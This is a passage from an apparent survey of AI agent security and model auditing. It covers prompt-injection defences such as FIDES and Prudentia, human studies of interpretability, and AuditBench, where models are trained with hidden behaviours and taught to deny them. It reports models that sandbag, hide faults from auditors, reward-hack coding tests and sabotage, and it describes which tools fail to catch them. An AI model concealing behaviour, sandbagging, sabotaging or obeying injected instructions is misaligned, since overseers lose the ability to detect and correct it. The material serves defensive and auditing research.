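- CaMeL and FIDES both assume that the user, the system prompt and the tools, including their descriptions, are trustworthy. Yet Syed and Yasaei found that agent models obeyed malicious instructions in those descriptions far more often than in the text that tools returned.
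- An agent can misunderstand an honest request, or invent a fact, without violating any policy.
- The labels follow data that moves directly from one place to another. In FIDES, someone who can see which tools the agent uses, and in what order, may still infer something about the confidential data behind those choices.

FIDES also allows a deliberate exception. The planning model can ask the isolated model a question with a restricted answer, such as yes or no, and a policy may let the agent act on that answer even though it came from untrusted text. A yes or no is too short to contain a hidden instruction, but it can still be false. If the question is whether a supplier's invoice is genuine, a dishonest supplier could benefit from a false yes.

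### What the protection costs

CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return, so it can't handle some ordinary requests. If a user asks an agent to complete today's tasks from a to-do list, the agent has to read the list before it can plan. FIDES allows the planning model to read a variable's contents, but everything the model decides afterwards counts as untrusted. With policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more AgentDojo tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1.

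According to Kolluri and colleagues, designs such as CaMeL and FIDES reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30% compared with undefended agents. They object that, in this comparison, a protected agent fails whenever it needs an exception, while an undefended agent may do anything without asking. Many companies require a person to approve each consequential action of an unprotected agent. Under that condition, a basic agent using the o3-mini model completed 24.3% of the tasks without help, and FIDES completed 50.1%.

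The objection is fair for companies that require approval, but the choice of policy also matters a lot. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two policies that a system called FORGE enforces on AgentDojo.

| Protection | Tasks completed when not under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in defence only | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| FORGE with its own policy | 62.5% | 0.9% |
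| FORGE with FIDES's policy | 33.2% | 0.6% |

FIDES's policy rejects consequential actions once the agent has encountered untrusted text. FORGE's own policy checks where the action and each of its details came from, and so permits some actions that FIDES's policy would block. It let the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks with almost the same protection. (These figures are for FIDES's policy inside another system, and the complete FIDES design might do better.)

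Strict labels also tend to spread. Anything derived from untrusted data becomes untrusted, so a long-running system may end up with hardly any data it can act on. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied this "label creep" in simulated systems of agents. How designers connected the agents and distributed the tools greatly affected how much usefulness the system lost, but no arrangement prevented the loss entirely. Designers therefore also need safe ways to relax a label.

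*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests ways to loosen restrictions based on labels. Code changes with a verified maintainer's signature could receive a less restrictive label, which would help the coding agent. Estimates of how much each source contributed to a result could also replace fixed labels. This would allow more work through, but the auditor would again have to ask how a graded trust score was calculated and where the threshold should be.

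### Who writes the policies and approves the exceptions

Users have little control over the labels in most of these designs. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, finds that users often label their own request but not the outside data or the tools. The developer must label those, which requires knowing which database fields an outsider can edit and which tools have serious consequences. One mistake, such as labelling a public comment field as trusted, would let hostile text through even though every check worked as written.

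Some systems give users more control. One offers a choice of three responses to a violation, and another accepts policies that users write as program code. In others, a language model predicts the policy from the user's request or past behaviour. This saves effort, but an auditor who reads the resulting rule cannot tell why the model chose it. A large collection of policies also needs testing as a whole, because rules that are easy to read individually can work badly together, like the two scorecards that never produced a refusal.

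When an action violates the policy, the agent can ask the user to approve it. Kolluri and colleagues counted how often this happened on AgentDojo with o3-mini. A basic agent that asked about every consequential action averaged 48.2 approvals per run of the full benchmark. Adding labels and policy checks reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8. Their own design, Prudentia, needed about 17. It gives the planning model information about the policies so that the model can avoid violating them. Prudentia also completed 59.1% of the tasks without any approval.

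These counts include only the tasks that the agents completed. In most failed attempts, the agent kept trying actions that the policy prohibited, so a real user would see more approval requests than these counts show. When the task was only to post a comment or upvote a post on simulated websites, Prudentia never had to ask for approval and blocked every attack. Attackers diverted a basic agent in 15% to 61% of the tests, depending on the model and the site.

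Prudentia reduces approval requests partly by letting users endorse a document instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can declare the email trustworthy once, and the agent does all ten without asking again. This makes her less likely to click "yes" without reading, a habit that Kolluri and colleagues call confirmation fatigue, but it also makes her one decision much more important. If she overlooks a hostile line in the email, the agent can act on that line too, whereas separate requests would have shown her the action before it happened. The experiments don't show which method is safer in practice, because they relied on the assumption that people would approve harmless actions and stop hostile ones.

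## What auditors find when they can see inside a system

The case for readable models assumes that people who see a model's parts will notice when one is wrong. The permission experiments by Kolluri and colleagues also rely on an assumption about people. Researchers have tested the assumption about readable models on simple models by showing some people the formula and others only the output. In language models, they have planted faults and counted how often auditors with different tools found them.

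### Reading a formula for apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most of them with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum, like the invented lender's formula, and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw the weights while others saw only the predicted price, and the model used either two inputs or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments, facts about them and predictions, so any difference between these groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

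In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. About a fifth of them had no model and only estimated the prices. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, a combination the model did not take into account. For a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, the model added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms and priced it much too high.

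People who saw the weights of the two-input model were much better at guessing its predictions, so the model was simulatable in Lipton's sense. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people given the eight-input model as a black box followed theirs. This made them less accurate, because participants would have done better on average by copying the model. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who didn't.

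The table shows how seeing the weights affected estimates for that apartment in each experiment. The gaps are in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | People compared | How much closer people stayed to the wrong price when they saw the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 998 | 0.2 |
| 2. Prices divided by ten | 598 | 0.3 |
| 3. Own estimate first | 802 | No significant difference |
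| 4. No warning | 397 | 0.4 |
| 4. With a warning | 403 | No significant difference |

These effects are modest. With a gap of 0.4 standard deviations, a randomly chosen person who saw the weights would be closer to the wrong price than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 60% of the time. By comparison, seeing the two-input model's weights in the first experiment improved people's guesses about its predictions by about 0.9 standard deviations.

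The third experiment suggests why the weights did harm. Participants priced all twelve apartments before they knew that there would be a model, and then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. The researchers measured the model's influence with

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

This measure is 0 for someone who ignores the model and 1 for someone who adopts its price, much like the index Pradhan and Goley used for the analyst. Seeing a simple formula did not increase the model's influence on ordinary apartments, and it no longer made people worse at correcting the large mistake. They had presumably already noticed the apartment's odd layout when they priced it themselves.

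The fourth experiment tested this explanation. Half the participants saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who didn't see the message, those who saw the weights did worse than those who didn't, as before. The difference disappeared among those who saw the message. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers overloaded people and drew their attention away from the apartment.

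They also considered anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have already given. In the first two experiments, people who saw the weights could predict the inflated price and may have stuck to it. People who didn't see them seem to have assumed the model would allow for the strange layout, and guessed lower. But the fourth experiment didn't ask for this guess and the gap remained, so anchoring cannot be the whole explanation.

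The weights that distracted the participants helped the researchers choose the unusual apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see that the formula gave too much credit for extra bathrooms, and they say that this would have been harder with a black box. Predicting from the formula where it would fail, and then building a case to test it, is close to what an auditor does. The participants judged one apartment after another, more like a loan officer or a caseworker. The result is therefore a stronger warning against showing a formula to loan officers than against giving it to auditors. The participants were also members of the public, paid between $1 and $2.50, and people with training might read a formula differently.

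### Data scientists and their charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that used 1994 US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. The researchers built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. Six participants saw the curves of an additive model, and the other five saw charts from SHAP, a tool that divides credit for a black-box model's prediction among its inputs.

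On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any expression of confusion or suspicion. Ten noticed that a model of 1994 incomes might not suit the present, but a question had pointed them towards it. Only four noticed the problem with age. One participant who missed it saw the peak at 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

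A doctor can object to the asthma curve in the pneumonia model because doctors know that asthma is dangerous. A jump in income at 38 is odd, but it contradicts nothing most people know, and people can easily invent a reason for it. An additive model displays both faults equally clearly, so catching one depends on having some other reason to doubt it.

In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, about half saw charts with rearranged labels that made the least important inputs appear the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable. But few of them wrote that anything looked suspicious, and they considered the model about as ready for use as people who saw the correct charts did. Readers of the additive model's charts answered factual questions about them more accurately than readers of SHAP's.

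Neither study had a comparison group without charts. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) included one in an experiment where 119 practitioners answered five multiple-choice questions about a similar model and its data. One group had only ordinary code, with hints on where to find more, and the other groups had static charts or an interactive dashboard.

| Tools | Correct answers | Minutes spent |
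|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | 59% | 19.7 |
| Additive model with charts | 44% | 3.9 |
| Black box with SHAP charts | 42% | 4.6 |
| Additive model with a dashboard | 41% | 3.3 |
| Black box with a dashboard | 42% | 4.6 |

Rudin considers the difference between a readable model and an explained black box decisive, but it hardly affected the scores here. Kaur and colleagues explain the result by arguing that even a faithful description can be unusable if people stop reading once they find an answer that seems good enough. They found that experience with machine learning did not make people less likely to settle for a plausible answer. People who were less confident in their answers tended to be more accurate.

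The design probably exaggerates the harm done by charts. Each question included a wrong answer that seemed obviously right after a quick look at the charts, and the group with ordinary code wasn't shown those charts. That group also had to run or write code, which took longer and may have made them think harder. The experiment shows that people can end up relying on charts instead of working carefully, but it doesn't show how they would do if they had the charts and still spent twenty minutes on the questions.

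Evidence from medicine is mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier studies, finds that explanations often increase clinicians' trust in a system without making that trust more appropriate. In some studies, clinicians accepted more incorrect advice when it came with an explanation, while in others they became better at rejecting it. Another review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, finds that clinicians' trust matched the system's competence in 11 of 57 studies. In one of these, which varied whether the advice was correct, explanations improved clinicians' overall ability to accept good advice and reject bad. But three of the 11 also reported some over-reliance or similar biases, particularly when the explanation seemed very reassuring or time was short.

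It may help auditors to form their own judgment before they see the system's. According to *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, requiring people to do this can reduce over-reliance on a system's advice, which fits the third apartment experiment. An auditor of the bank's model could read an application and write down a competence score before looking at the system's score.

### Hiding a fault for auditors to find

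The researchers in these experiments knew where the models were wrong because the models were simple or the data contained planted errors. Nobody has a complete list of a large language model's faults, so researchers plant one in these models too. In an auditing game, one group trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and teams that don't know what it is try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 game run by Anthropic in which three of four teams detected a hidden tendency to exploit flaws in how developers reward models during training.

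Auditing games with people are hard to repeat because qualified auditors are scarce and can't replay a game once they know the answer. An AI agent can start fresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that tests a model through hundreds of parallel conversations. The agent uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours.

AuditBench extends this to 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, several of which concern how a model treats particular people or interests. One makes the model defer to users even when they are wrong. Another makes it give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally, and a third makes it subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests.

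The researchers trained two versions of Llama 3.3 70B to show each behaviour. They trained one on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other on 40,000 invented documents reporting that a model with its name behaved this way. They then trained each version not to admit the behaviour, using two methods, which gave four models for each behaviour. The weaker method used examples of successful concealment, and the stronger one also penalised confessions.

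The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing and set that model's system prompt, and in most tests it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

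### What helped the auditing agent

Three of the tools change how the agent prompts the model, without using the model's activations. Prefilling writes the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Text completion removes the chat format and has the model continue raw text. Sheshadri and colleagues call these black-box tools, but an ordinary customer of a chat service may not have this much access.

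Each of these tools also had an assisted version, in which a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts and returned all the results to the agent.

| Additional tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, unassisted | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Prefilling, assisted | 51.6% |
| User sampling, assisted | 53.2% |
| Text completion, assisted | 58.0% |
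| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five white-box tools used the model's activations. Two steered the model, one towards honesty and the other towards confession. A sparse autoencoder split the activations into a large number of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. The logit lens translated activations from a middle layer into the words they would produce if the model stopped there. The fifth tool, an activation oracle, was a language model trained to describe activations in plain language.

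White-box tools helped with only one of the four kinds of model. With the weaker concealment training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents, but made almost no difference for models trained on demonstrations (34.4% compared with 33.5%). With the stronger concealment training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 percentage points for models trained on documents and by 3.8 points for models trained on demonstrations. The assisted black-box tools did better than the white-box tools even where the white-box tools helped most.

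This is evidence against these particular tools more than against access to activations in general. The sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle examined activations from 50 general prompts, and a behaviour that appears only when someone discusses a particular law may leave little trace in those activations. By contrast, the agent could give the assisted black-box tools a hint about what to explore. The agent also received only one additional tool at a time, whereas a developer auditing its own model would normally have both the best black-box tool and access to activations. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether activations would help an auditor who already has that black-box tool.

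The best tool may also have succeeded partly because of how the researchers planted the faults. Text completion has a model continue a document, and half the models had learned their behaviour from documents about themselves. On those models, assisted text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs with the weaker concealment training and 82.6% with the stronger. Its advantage was much smaller on the models that had learned from demonstrations. When those models also had the stronger concealment training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

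### Why a useful tool may not help its user

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence when tested separately and still fail to help the agent, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. One cause was that the agent often didn't use the tool. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could prefill the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway.

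Another cause was distraction. In some tests, the agent could read 50 summaries of conversations that Petri, a separate auditing program, had already held with the model. The agent then questioned the model about a third as often as usual. With the summaries, it found deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Many of Petri's conversations involved opportunities for serious sabotage, so the agent spent time on suspicions such as self-preservation. Steering models towards honesty also distracted the agent, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

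The agent also failed when it had the relevant evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test results without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder picked out features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. The data scientists who saw the jump at age 38 had made a similar mistake. This kind of mistake can also happen without internal evidence. Petri's summaries clearly described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

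Internal evidence sometimes led the agent to the right question. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific legislation. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs using chat alone and in eight with the sparse autoencoder, where features about regulation and criticism of government prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two of the assisted black-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues had used this model, along with 11 others, to develop their tools, so these figures may be higher than they would be for a new model.

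None of the white-box tools helped with the model that praised Anthropic's researchers. Using assisted user sampling, the agent found this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the other. Both versions had the weaker concealment training. When asked to write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. The same method could help an auditor look for hidden trust rules, because the invented users may show who a rule is about.

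### How planted faults differ from natural ones

A planted fault comes from a short period of training on one subject. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that such training changes a small, easily read part of the activations. An agent that compared activations from before and after the training could identify the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that only prompted the model. Faults that develop throughout training may be more spread out, and an auditor may have no earlier version of the model to compare. If so, AuditBench is too favourable to white-box tools, and their weak results there are more discouraging.

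In another respect, planted faults may be harder to find than natural ones. The AuditBench models had learned to deny their behaviour, while the shopping agents that Song and colleagues tested had not been trained to hide their preference for Walmart. Anyone who ran the right comparison could find that preference, but it was hard to think of the comparison and to run it on enough examples.

The scoring also differs from a real audit. A run counts as a success if one of its ten guesses is right, but a developer with ten suspicions would still have to find out which were false. Every AuditBench model has a planted fault, so the results don't measure how often the agent would report a fault in a harmless model. Llama already had some quirks before the extra training, so the agent could also report a real problem and receive no credit.

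### Whether an auditor needs to see inside

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that auditors can do without internal evidence. A trained model is a program that gives the same output whenever it receives the same input and the same random seed. Trusting it therefore means predicting its behaviour. Shen describes what the user relies on as a contract, which specifies the inputs the model will face, the tasks it must do and what counts as success. The auditor has to estimate

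P(the model fulfils the contract | the evidence about its behaviour)

Evidence about a model can come from tests, from mathematical proofs about its design, or from reading its internals. Shen concludes that an auditor who can run the model at will has enough access to judge it, and that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and patients learn to trust a pacemaker by checking their own pulse. An explanation may also be unreliable, so the auditor has to verify it as well as the model.

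Much of the evidence so far suggests that seeing inside a system does little to help people find or correct its errors. The auditors of Amsterdam's welfare model could read its formula, but they found its biases by counting how often it flagged people wrongly. The best tools in AuditBench did not use the models' activations, and people who saw the weights of a model that predicted apartment prices were no better at correcting its errors.

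Random testing can easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose a coding agent obeys anyone who mentions a certain project name, and one in a thousand realistic messages mentions it. An auditor who samples such messages at random needs about 3,000 of them to have a 95% chance of including one that does. If the rate is one in a million, the auditor needs about three million. Even with unlimited access to the model, the auditor wouldn't know which message to send. If the rule were readable, the auditor would see the name immediately.

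Shen accepts part of this objection. He distinguishes cases where the auditor has plenty of representative examples and can measure success directly from cases where the auditor has to infer success from other evidence. He also grants that interpretability can reduce the amount of data needed, and can help when nobody has specified the contract precisely. So even if interpretability isn't necessary, as he claims, it may still be the more efficient way to find some faults.

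A model that behaves differently during tests creates a harder problem, because more tests of the same kind would only produce more misleading evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a game by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify the models that were sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their ability. This is the most direct experimental support here for giving auditors more than black-box access, and GPT-6 Astra's ability to sandbag undetected makes the concern practical. But white-box methods won't necessarily work either. On the AuditBench models that concealed their faults best, white-box tools did slightly worse than ordinary chat.

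Auditors can also use internal evidence to decide what to test, then use the model's behaviour to confirm the fault. The apartment researchers used the formula to choose a test, and the auditing agent used features about regulation in the same way. Because both relied on behaviour for confirmation, a misleading feature would have wasted some time without producing a false accusation. This procedure does not work on a model that hides a fault whenever it detects a test, since its behaviour would not confirm the fault.

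### Audits before release

Developers already use auditing agents before they release a model. Anthropic built its conversational agent for the assessment of Claude 4, and the agent found behaviours that the company described in the model's system card, a report on how it tested the model. One was a state that Anthropic called "spiritual bliss". The agent found it through conversation, so the evidence for it was behavioural.

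Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether Anthropic's audit would detect a model trying to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated agent examined three models trained for sabotage and two harmless ones. They identified all three saboteurs and did not flag either of the others. Unlike AuditBench, this test could have revealed false alarms, but two harmless models are too few to estimate well how common they are. Tossing a coin for each model would classify all five correctly one time in 32.

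The saboteurs had not learned to conceal what they were doing, and Treutlein and colleagues limit their conclusion to overt sabotage by current Claude models. The nearest evidence on concealed faults comes from AuditBench's hardest group, the models that learned from demonstrations and received the stronger concealment training. On those models, the agent succeeded in 22.2% of runs on average across the tools, even with ten guesses per run.
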